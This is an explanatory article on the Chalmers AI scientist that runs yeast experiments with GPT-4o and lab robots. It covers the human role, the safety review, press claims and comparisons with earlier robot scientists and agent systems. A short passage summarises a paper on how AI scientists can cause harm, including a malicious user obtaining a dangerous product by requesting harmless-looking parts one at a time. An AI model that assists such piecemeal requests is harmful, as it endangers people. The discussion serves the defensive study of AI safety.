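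Brunnsåker presents his formula as a concept and leaves its exact implementation open. He says the thesis's experiments were mostly too small to justify using it in full, which is fair for a study with eight plates. He says the Chalmers system includes these considerations "softly", through prompts such as one asking GPT-4o for the hypothesis likely to be most informative. However, the journal article's criteria for choosing between drafts do not mention information. A language model's opinion is also hard to weigh against the cost of a plate unless it comes with probabilities that someone has checked against real results.

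The eight completed experiments are too few to give reliable probabilities. The system could begin with rough estimates, such as the 43 percent above, and improve them as results came in. The group plans something similar for Genesis, a future robot scientist with 1,000 small bioreactors. According to Gower and colleagues, Genesis should use each round of results to refine its theory of yeast and choose experiments by weighing the information each would provide against its cost and time.

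## What did people still have to do?

People designed the research, did part of the laboratory work and explained the results. Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge the laboratory work but write that the system needs no intellectual input from people "beyond defining the framework's scope and limitations", which is a broad exception.

| Stage | What people did | Kind of involvement |
|---|---|---|
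| Choosing what to study | Picked yeast, the databases and the traits, and set the form of the hypotheses | Intellectual direction |
| Designing the tests | Split hypotheses into two causal links, and wrote the prompts, laboratory protocols and statistical scripts | Intellectual direction |
| Supplying the laboratory | Mixed stock solutions and made reference samples | Physical labour |
| Approving each plan | Checked it for safety | Oversight |
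| Running the experiment | Moved some plates and carried files between unconnected machines | Physical labour |
| Interpreting the results | Suggested mechanisms, judged what was new and wrote the article | Intellectual direction |
| Publishing | Took responsibility for the work | Oversight |

### The physical work

The article lists Brunnsåker, Naval and Bjurström under "investigation", a category that normally covers performing experiments and collecting data. They moved plates by hand, probably between the Hamilton robot, Eve and the mass spectrometer. Moving plates and files takes no scientific judgement, but a mistake could ruin an experiment. For example, if someone loaded the wrong run list, the software could match metabolite profiles to the wrong mixtures.

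People make the reference samples from yeast grown overnight, using a manual version of the robots' methanol and ethanol procedure. One frozen batch can probably serve many experiments.

Brunnsåker and colleagues do not report how many hours people spent on these jobs, but even short jobs would add up in a larger study. If each plate took half an hour of human work, testing all 1,933 hypotheses would take about 970 hours, more than half a working year. The robots would also have to wait whenever a plate needed moving and nobody was there.

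In his thesis, Brunnsåker describes the remaining human steps as "easily automated if need be". The journal article more cautiously calls them "in principle addressable". More specialized robots, or a layout with fewer handovers, could eliminate the plate transfers, and another layer of software could schedule work across all the machines. The researchers do not suggest a way to automate the stock solutions or reference samples.

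Preparing stocks is physical work, but which compounds the laboratory has in stock also affects what the system tests. The system tested aminoadipate because the laboratory did not have the top-ranked compound.

### Did the system need intellectual input?

The researchers' claim is defensible if it refers only to running the system. Once the prompts and scripts were ready, nobody needed a new idea to get from a ranked hypothesis to a statistical result. (The decision to follow up the formic acid experiment may be an exception.)

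But setting the "scope" included most of what a biologist would call designing the study. People decided that each hypothesis would link an amino acid to a trait, that the area under the growth curve would represent growth, and that an interaction effect would count as evidence. Brunnsåker's list of contributions includes conceiving the experimental designs and analysing the data.

People did most of this thinking once, before the first plate, so their share of the thinking behind each experiment falls as more experiments are run. That share was large with eight experiments, but it would be small if the same design ran a thousand plates. It would grow again if the team wanted to test a different kind of hypothesis, because that would need new programming.

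The claim also leaves out interpretation. The automated analysis ends with a short summary for a person to read, which can report that arginine made caffeine more harmful. People proposed that TORC1 was responsible, judged that the interaction was new, and chose which results to highlight in the abstract. The researchers say they used AI in writing the article only to check grammar and improve clarity. The system therefore needed a good deal of intellectual help to turn the measurement into a scientific finding, though it needed little to produce the measurement.

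### How does the safety review work?

A person reviews each plan after GPT-4o chooses the best draft and before GPT-4o converts it into a JSON file. GPT-4o already considers safety when choosing a draft, but the laboratory's regulations also require a human check. Brunnsåker and colleagues do not name the regulations. EU law requires employers to assess the risks before new work with hazardous chemicals begins, so some form of review was probably unavoidable.

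A competent reviewer could stop a plan that used a dangerous compound, an excessive dose or two chemicals that react badly together. The published experiments posed little risk of this kind. If each well held 100 microlitres, the 40 caffeine wells on a plate would contain about 4 milligrams of caffeine in total, a small fraction of the amount in a cup of coffee. The methanol and boiling ethanol are more hazardous, but they are part of a standard procedure that is the same for every plan.

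The review happens too early to catch later mistakes, such as a stock solution of the wrong strength, a spill by a robot, or an error in the JSON file. If GPT-4o turned 5 mM into 50 mM in that file, the robots could run a dose that nobody had approved. No well can be more concentrated than the stock solution, but the stock may be far more concentrated than the approved dose. A simple improvement would be for a person to approve a summary generated from the final file.

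A safety reviewer who rejects a plan also helps choose the research question, even if unintentionally, and so can influence what a system discovers. In an earlier study included in Brunnsåker's thesis, a model ranked features of yeast genes by their importance for growth. The team passed over some highly ranked features for safety reasons, for example because they involved carcinogenic compounds, and tested whether the nutrient inositol protects yeast against salt.

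Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest automating the review by adding agents that search chemical safety databases and check plans against the laboratory's own rules. Looking up single compounds should be easy because the system gives each one a standard identifier. Mixtures are harder because the entries for two chemicals may not show what happens when they are mixed. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes automatic checks that AI-designed experiments were properly specified, but such checks are not enough because a properly specified experiment can still be dangerous.

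For this laboratory, a list of approved combinations might work better than adding more agents. The eight experiments used seven stressors and nine supplements and controls, which makes 63 possible pairs. A chemist could approve all 63 once, with a maximum dose for each compound, and an ordinary script could block everything else. People would then have to review only new compounds and higher doses.

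### Should safeguards come before autonomy?

Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that automated safety review "remains an area of active development". In support, they cite Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025), who make the stronger argument in *Risks of AI scientists* that developers must put risk control ahead of autonomy.

Their main reason is that a plan can be correct at every step and still cause harm. An AI scientist might follow a chemical procedure perfectly and produce a toxic gas that an experienced chemist would have expected. The language model may lack specialized safety knowledge, or have no information about an instrument beyond the commands it accepts. Checking each action separately is not enough, because harmless actions can be dangerous in combination. A malicious user could exploit this by requesting the harmless-looking parts of a dangerous product one at a time.

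Tang and colleagues also consider existing safety tests too narrow. One benchmark, SciMT-Safety, measures whether a model refuses malicious requests and helps with benign ones. A model could do well on it and still cause an accident while carrying out a legitimate request.

Until better safeguards exist, they recommend that experts supervise systems closely and let them run autonomously only in well-understood, lower-risk settings. A system that met safety targets could be given more autonomy. For critical tools, they suggest a committee of human experts might have to approve each request. They accept that more thorough checks would slow the work.

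Tang and colleagues base their argument on plausible ways for things to go wrong, not on accident rates. They did not test attacks on existing systems, and they say their analysis does not apply to robustly designed systems with comprehensive safety measures.

The Chalmers system already follows much of their advice. Baker's yeast is harmless to most people, the laboratory procedures are largely fixed, the robots can use only compounds in stock, and a person approves every plan. With the stakes this low, replacing the review of routine amino acid plates with a list of approved combinations would add little risk. The case for human approval would be much stronger if the system worked with toxic drugs or disease-causing microbes.

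### How accurate were the announcements?

The university published its announcement in English and Swedish on the same day. Wik's English version has "autonomously" in the headline and "minimal human intervention" in the summary. The headline of the Swedish version, Chalmers University of Technology's *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), goes further. Its second half translates as "autonomous AI runs the research itself". Evertiq, a trade outlet, based its story on the Swedish version and exaggerated the university's already exaggerated claim by adding "entirely" to its own headline.

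"Minimal human intervention" fairly describes the work on each plate, although nobody outside the team can check this without a record of hours. "Autonomously" fits only the stages from ranking the hypotheses to calculating the statistics, except for the safety review and the manual transfers. The researchers treat a "truly autonomous" system as a goal that better scheduling software could help them reach. Neither version of the announcement mentions the safety review, the stock solutions or the plates that people carried.

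The new system does not meet the group's own definition of a robot scientist. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *King Lab*, a robot scientist can form hypotheses, test them, interpret the results and repeat the cycle "in a fully automatic manner".

Confusion about the human role predates the Chalmers system. When King and his colleagues presented their first robot scientist in January 2004, *Researchers Create Robot Scientist* quoted King as saying there was "no human intellectual input" in designing the experiments or interpreting the data. In a similar quotation in Innovations Report's *World’s first “robot scientist” proves a major success in the lab* (2004), the robot does this work "under our supervision". The two statements could both be true, but they give very different impressions of the human role.

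### What would be left for scientists?

King says people remain essential to set research priorities, interpret the broader significance of results and ensure ethical oversight. He and Tiukova both emphasize that autonomous AI will, for now, augment scientists rather than replace them, though they expect it to take over more of the routine cycle of generating and testing hypotheses. An earlier Chalmers University of Technology article, *Chalmers' Robot Scientist ready for drug discovery*, stated the goal of making human scientists "orders of magnitude more productive".

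This account of the human role is more realistic than the claim about "scope and limitations" because it includes interpretation, and it also matches what happened in the yeast study.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes an arrangement in which scientists choose which experiments to pursue, while AI reviews hypotheses as results come in and keeps a record linking each result to its hypothesis. The Chalmers system also keeps this record, but its software ranks the experiments and a person can only veto them on safety grounds. Letting software choose is reasonable when a mistake wastes one plate of yeast, but the case for leaving the choice to people is stronger in medicine, where an experiment may be slow and expensive or involve patients.

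Lotz and Wenzel expect researchers to spend more of their time steering and supervising, and insist that people remain the responsible authors. The Chalmers article follows this principle, since all seven authors agreed to be accountable for the work.

But supervision requires expertise, which automation may make harder to acquire. Brunnsåker warns that early-career researchers could lose opportunities for hands-on learning and critical thinking. Someone who has never planned a yeast experiment would probably be worse at spotting a bad plan. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* recommends that laboratories consider which tasks they should not automate, even if automation would save time. It compares this to teaching children to write by hand, which is slower than typing but better for their learning. A laboratory could have its students plan some experiments themselves and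 compare their plans with GPT-4o's.

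## How does it differ from earlier robot scientists and other AI scientists?

King's earlier machines worked on narrower problems than the Chalmers AI scientist, though some made more use of their results. Language-model systems such as Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin cover far more of biology, but people do the laboratory work.

### The 2004 robot scientist

King's first robot scientist worked out which yeast gene codes for which enzyme. It covered only the pathway that makes the three aromatic amino acids, about ten reactions. Biologists already knew the answers, so the team could score the machine's answers.

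*The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) describes a logical model in which a strain grows only if its reactions form a path from the nutrients in the medium to all three amino acids. If a deletion strain fails to grow on the basic medium but grows when a compound from halfway along the path is added, the missing enzyme probably acts before that compound. Reasoning from an observation to a fact that would explain it is called abduction.

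The robot chose each experiment by estimating what the whole search would cost. Roughly,

expected cost = price of this experiment + average price of the others × expected number still needed.

Suppose eight hypotheses are equally likely and every experiment costs £10. An experiment that splits them four and four leaves two more experiments to do whatever the result, so the expected cost is £30. An experiment that singles out one hypothesis has a one-in-eight chance of ending the search. Otherwise it leaves seven hypotheses and about three more experiments, so the expected cost is about £36. The formula therefore gives the even split a lower expected cost unless the other experiment is much cheaper.

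King, Whelan and colleagues (2004) report in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* that this strategy cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as picking at random. It also did as well as the best human scientists who tried the task. King's group was therefore weighing information against cost in a laboratory two decades before Brunnsåker proposed doing so. Their hardware was cruder, with people moving plates in and out of the incubators and about 25 percent noise in the growth readings.

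### Adam and the orphan enzymes

Adam applied the same approach to supposedly open questions about orphan enzymes. These enzymes carry out reactions that biologists believe happen in yeast, but nobody knows which genes code for them. For each one, Adam's software looked for genes that code for the same class of enzyme in other species, then searched yeast for genes with similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis that the yeast gene codes for the orphan enzyme.

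To test a hypothesis, Adam grew normal yeast and a strain without the candidate gene, each with and without a metabolite from near the orphan reaction. If the hypothesis was right, the metabolite should affect the two strains differently. Each of the four combinations filled 24 wells of a 96-well plate.

*The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reports 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Eighteen passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A literature search then showed that one of those 18 was probably wrong and that biologists already had good evidence for five others, evidence that was missing from Adam's database. That left 12 new findings.

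Adam's probable mistake was to identify BCY1 as the gene for an enzyme that breaks down glutamine. All 11 metabolites Adam tested gave the predicted kind of result. But BCY1 is known to code for part of a protein that controls other enzymes, and that role may be enough to explain the changes in growth. The paper's *Supporting Online Material* traces the error to Adam's model of metabolism, which contained no control mechanisms.

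Growth is only indirect evidence about an enzyme, so the team also checked some of Adam's results by hand. For one enzyme, which helps yeast make lysine, they purified the proteins from Adam's three candidate genes and tested them in vitro. All three had the predicted activity. Brunnsåker and colleagues report no comparable check of their interactions by a different method.

Adam was also more physically automated than the Chalmers system. It could start more than 1,000 experiments a day, and a technician only had to add supplies and remove waste. King and his colleagues still called the hardware and software "brittle" and advised having a technician nearby.

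### Eve as a drug screener

*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* reports that the team commissioned Eve in early 2009 to search for drugs. For *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (2015), Williams, Bilsland and colleagues engineered some yeast strains to depend on an enzyme from a parasite and others to depend on the human version. Eve grew the strains together and tested one compound at a time. A promising compound slows the strains that depend on the parasite enzyme but not those that depend on the human one.

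That paper's best-known result is that TNP-470, a compound previously investigated as a cancer drug, inhibited the enzyme DHFR from the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* at 0.16 micromolar. Inhibiting the human enzyme took more than 165 micromolar. The discovery seems to have come from an ordinary screen in which Eve tested every one of about 1,600 existing drugs, not from its learning software.

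That software predicted a compound's activity from its chemical structure. In the main test, it learned from 4,800 compounds, then chose three further batches of 96, favouring compounds with high predicted activity or high uncertainty. After each batch it added the new results to its training data. In simulations based on a complete screen of 14,400 compounds, the cheapest policy was to test between a third and a half of the library and accept missing some useful compounds.

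Eve was not fully automatic in 2015 either. People engineered the yeast, defined the problem, maintained the machine and started some of the programs between steps.

### A loop that revised its own model

The closest precedent for the Chalmers work is a later study with Eve. In *Closed-loop cycles of experiment design, execution, and learning*, Coutant, Roper and colleagues (2019) ran three cycles to improve a model of the diauxic shift, yeast's switch from glucose to ethanol. The model combined a network of genes that control the shift with a model of metabolism.

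1. Software expanded a published model using existing data. The expanded version was better at predicting the growth of 192 deletion strains.

2. Eve ran 80 experiments that software had chosen to be informative and 80 on regulatory genes picked at random. The software revised one copy of the model with each set of results. Both copies then predicted the growth of 281 test strains better than before.

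3. Eve tested 81 strains on which the two copies disagreed most. The copy that had learned from the chosen experiments made significantly better predictions.

The final model contained 92 more genes (+45 percent) and 1,048 more interactions (+147 percent) than the published one. All the additions must have come from existing data in the first cycle, because the software could only remove interactions in the second. Experiments by the robot, Eve, helped to prune the model rather than expand it.

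Coutant and colleagues showed that choosing experiments carefully improved the model more than choosing them at random. This comparison is the most valuable part of their study, and the Chalmers study has no equivalent. Their data were weaker, though, because Eve measured only growth and glucose, and they describe their cycles as semiautomated.

### Genesis

King's group is building Genesis, a robot scientist meant to do this kind of model revision on a large scale. In *Genesis*, Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues (2024) plan for it to run 1,000 cycles a day, each with its own hypothesis, experiment and interpretation. Each bioreactor would provide data on about 100 metabolites and the activity of about 6,000 genes. The group hopes to show a hundredfold cost advantage over a human scientist in a standard laboratory.

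In 2024, Genesis had 12 working bioreactors. The group planned to expand this unit to 48 and then connect 21 such units, for 1,008 bioreactors in total. At the planned speed, Genesis could run one cycle for each of the Chalmers system's 1,933 hypotheses in two days. Running them one 20-hour plate at a time would take more than four years. But most of the planned capacity did not yet exist, and the group still had to connect the bioreactors to the mass spectrometer.

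### What does the 2026 system add?

The most visible addition is the language model, GPT-4o. It can fill in a plan for a new stressor and supplement without a programmer writing rules for each case, although people fixed the basic structure of the experiments. Adam used a standard design, with two strains and a metabolite, for every hypothesis about an orphan enzyme.

Metabolomics is probably the more important advance for biology. Tiukova and colleagues say that having only growth measurements "greatly limited" what they could learn from the diauxic shift study. The Chalmers system can also check whether a supplement accumulated in the cells.

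Formal records of hypotheses predate the Chalmers system. Adam's records linked 6.6 million growth readings to more than 10,000 units of research, in the same logical language that the Chalmers database uses. The 2026 version can describe a change in a cell's state whatever its cause, and the system searches old results before planning a new experiment.

However, the Chalmers system learns less from its results than its predecessors did. The 2004 robot discarded hypotheses after each result, Eve retrained its predictions after each batch, and the 2019 software revised its model. The Chalmers system followed up one result but did not change its original rules or weights.

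*Virtual cells*, a review of computer models of cells, counts a laboratory test of a prediction as validation. For closed-loop feedback, the result must also update the model, and the update must affect a later decision. By that standard, the 2019 study closed its loop more fully than the 2026 system, even though people ran more of the steps in the earlier study.

### Co-Scientist, Robin and the aptamer agents

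Nature published papers on Co-Scientist and Robin on 19 May 2026. Both systems use teams of language-model agents and start from the scientific literature and a question in ordinary language.

Co-Scientist runs on Google's Gemini models. Its agents generate hypotheses, debate them and develop the better ones (Google DeepMind, 2026). In the study of acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, it suggested existing drugs that might work against the disease and wrote up each idea in the style of a grant proposal. Expert oncologists then chose which to test, according to Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026). Some of the drugs killed leukaemia cells selectively at concentrations that doctors could use.

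Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* lists two other tests. The system proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, and experiments on organoids (small lab-grown tissues) supported them. It also arrived at a mechanism of bacterial gene exchange that researchers at Imperial College had discovered but not yet published. The second result is good evidence that the system can produce a correct hypothesis, but the discovery was not new.

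Robin, from the research organization FutureHouse, goes further in that its agents also analyse the laboratory data. The developers applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Robin suggested treating it by helping a layer of cells behind the retina engulf debris, and proposed drugs that might do so. One was ripasudil, which doctors already use for another eye disease. It worked on cells in the laboratory, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity in treated cells, and its analysis pointed to the gene ABCA1 as a possible part of the mechanism.

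People carried out Robin's experiments, and the paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), calls the approach "semi-autonomous". Robin uses o4-mini and Claude 3.7, which date from 2025, so like the Chalmers system, it is older than its publication date suggests.

In a more recent example with a tighter laboratory loop, a failed experiment changed what the system tried next. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes agents that search for aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold and bind to a target. Tests against several targets showed that some candidates were binding to the wrong ones. The agents identified the cause from raw sequencing data, switched to DNA strands with different structures and restored selectivity.

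| System | What proposes the hypotheses? | Who or what designs the experiment? | Who or what runs it? | What returns to the system? | What did the laboratory confirm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers AI scientist | Logic learner and regression | GPT-4o, within a structure set by people | Robots, with some manual help | Growth and metabolite data, used for one follow-up | Two of the first seven predictions about resistance, and the direction of the follow-up |
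| Co-Scientist | Language-model agents | Agents write proposals and experts choose among them | Scientists | Mainly the agents' critiques of each other's ideas | Drug candidates in leukaemia cells, and fibrosis targets in organoids |
| Robin | Language-model agents | Agents propose the strategy and follow-ups | Scientists | Laboratory data, which agents analyse | Ripasudil's effect on retinal cells |
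| Aptamer agents | Language-model agents | Agents choose which DNA structures to pursue | Laboratory screening and sequencing | Sequencing data from each round | Improved selectivity for the target |

The confirmations in the last column are hard to compare. A drug that works on cells in a dish may fail in patients, and both Nature papers say their candidates need further testing. The Chalmers interactions have no medical promise of this kind, but the robots tested them directly in the organism the hypotheses were about.

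### Is it better to fix the hypotheses or let the system read?

The Chalmers system is limited to hypotheses that its rules and measurements allow, whereas Robin and Co-Scientist can propose almost any hypothesis a language model can express.

Gower and colleagues defend the restrictive approach using Adam as an example. Each of Adam's hypotheses linked one gene to one class of enzyme, and the team left out many facts that the model could have included. This kept the search manageable and let Adam test everything it proposed. With a richer model, Adam might have proposed experiments it could not do. Gower and colleagues also warn against relying on language models to judge theories, because scientists know little about how the models were trained and cannot examine them properly.

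A fixed list also makes it easier to measure how well a system chooses. The 2004 and 2019 studies could compare chosen experiments with random ones because both came from a defined set. Oncologists picked which of Co-Scientist's leukaemia drug proposals to test, so it is difficult to separate their skill from the agents'. Testing some of the rejected proposals would help.

The main argument for open-ended reading is that a fixed system is limited by the gaps in its database. Adam treated some enzymes as orphans although the evidence was already in the literature, and it misjudged BCY1 because its model lacked control mechanisms. An agent that searched the literature might have avoided both problems. Another argument is range. Robin went from a disease to a process in the cell, then to a drug and a possible mechanism, and the Chalmers logic learner could not take any of those steps.

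However, reading widely does not guarantee original ideas. According to Clinical Laboratory International, Olivier Elemento pointed out in a commentary on the two Nature papers that the confirmed hypotheses largely recombine facts already in the literature. Robin's developers told The Scientist, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that the result was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo.

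Logic-led systems face an older version of this criticism. Ada Lovelace wrote in the nineteenth century that a computing machine could only do what people knew how to order it to do. King and his colleagues discussed this objection in 2009 and accepted that Adam's discoveries were modest, though not trivial. Recombining known facts can still be useful if nobody has connected them before.

King's group does not reject open-ended hypotheses. Tiukova and colleagues suggest that hallucinations, which are unacceptable in a list of references, may be useful as hypotheses if a laboratory can test them. Zenil, Tegner and colleagues (2026), including King, argue for "graded autonomy", in which systems work at machine speed but remain tied to human priorities and verifiable mechanisms.

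Combining the two designs looks more promising than using either alone. A language model could propose a hypothesis from the literature, and ordinary software could reject it unless it fitted the formal language, cited its sources and matched an experiment the robots could run. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same biological problem, so the case for either depends mostly on argument.

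Whichever design proposes the hypothesis, something other than another language model should judge the result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, warns that a single fabricated result can enter a system's store of knowledge and mislead every later run. The Chalmers system is fairly well protected against this because it tests hypotheses with statistics on laboratory measurements.

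### Why is laboratory feedback so difficult?

The same survey classified only nine systems as closed-loop. Seven of these closed the loop with a mechanical check, such as running a program. Only one, the materials-discovery system CAMEO, had been externally validated by physical experiments. CAMEO dates from 2020 and does not use a language model.

Zitnik and colleagues explain that biology lags behind mathematics and program search because each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative. In mathematics and program search, software can often check a candidate solution as soon as it appears, at almost no cost. A system can therefore generate huge numbers of candidates, keep the best and learn from the rest, which has improved bounds on problems open for decades. In biomedicine, they describe the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

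Noise like the 2004 robot's makes the search much longer. With perfect yes-or-no experiments, three are enough to find the right one of eight equally likely hypotheses. If a quarter of the results are wrong, each result gives at most about 0.19 bits of information instead of 1, so the search needs about 3 / 0.19 ≈ 16 results on average to become reliable. At 20 hours each, 16 experiments in a row would take 13 days instead of two and a half.

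Replicates on one plate can reduce random noise without adding days, but they do not make the next result arrive sooner. Even a precise result can be hard to learn from, because a failed prediction has several possible causes, as with glutamine and acetic acid.

Feedback is also sparse. A program that learns from its mistakes may need hundreds of outcomes, but the whole Chalmers study produced eight new experiments. Choosing problems that can be tested quickly can help. DNA is quick to make and read, which is probably one reason aptamers suit a multi-round loop, whereas testing a drug in patients can take years.

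Another approach is to draw more general lessons from each round. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) describes GALILEO, a drug-discovery system that uses laboratory results to change later decisions and to contribute to a reusable design rule. The Chalmers study could yield one such rule, based on which supplements built up inside the cells.
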